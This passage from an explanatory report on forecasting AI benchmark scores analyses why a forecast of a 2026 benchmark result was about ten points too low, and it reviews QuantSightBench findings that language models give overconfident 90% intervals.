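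The mixture forecast erred in the other direction on the April 2026 score of 93.9%, with a median of 83.9%, ten points too low. Anthropic published the score on the day it announced the model, so publication did not contribute to the error. Eligibility would have mattered if the question had closed in May and counted only public models, because the best public model, Opus 4.8, had scored 88.6%. It made no difference for the actual August deadline, because Fable 5 had scored 95% by then.

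Raising the ceiling to 100% moves the median only to 85.7%, so the ceiling explains less than two points of the error. Memorised fixes might account for up to 3.5 of the remaining eight points, because that is the most by which Anthropic's filter narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over its predecessor. That leaves roughly five points or more for ability, though Anthropic's harness may have contributed some of this, and no test shows how much. Mythos Preview was only a month or two ahead of the general trend, which accounts for about one point here, so most of the gain was specific to this benchmark. The forecaster's main mistake was assuming that the slow progress of late 2025 would continue.

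The same event made the Metaculus forecast look too optimistic, because Mythos Preview passed 90% three months later than forecasters had expected. Someone who looked only at that miss would conclude that forecasts for this benchmark should be lower, even though the February forecast was too low.

### Forecasts made by AI models

A forecaster might ask an AI model for the percentiles. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. The models could search a fixed set of news articles from January to August 2025, and the answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026.

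None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. If a model's errors are normally distributed and its intervals are centred correctly, Gemini's intervals would have to be about 30% wider to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's almost 90% wider.

These results don't transfer directly to benchmark scores. The questions came from business, politics, sport and other news, and coverage was worst for very large numbers, which don't occur in percentage scores. Newer models did better than older ones from the same developer, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. AI models may still be useful forecasters overall. *AI forecasting in 2026* finds them better than the general public, though worse than the best human forecasters.

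When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for intervals without specifying a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%, and Opus 4.6's from 74% to 67%. More reasoning raised Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. A forecaster who uses a model should therefore ask for the 10th and 90th percentiles and check the model's intervals on past benchmark questions whose answers it can't have seen. Without results from such a check, widening the model's interval by about a third is a reasonable start.
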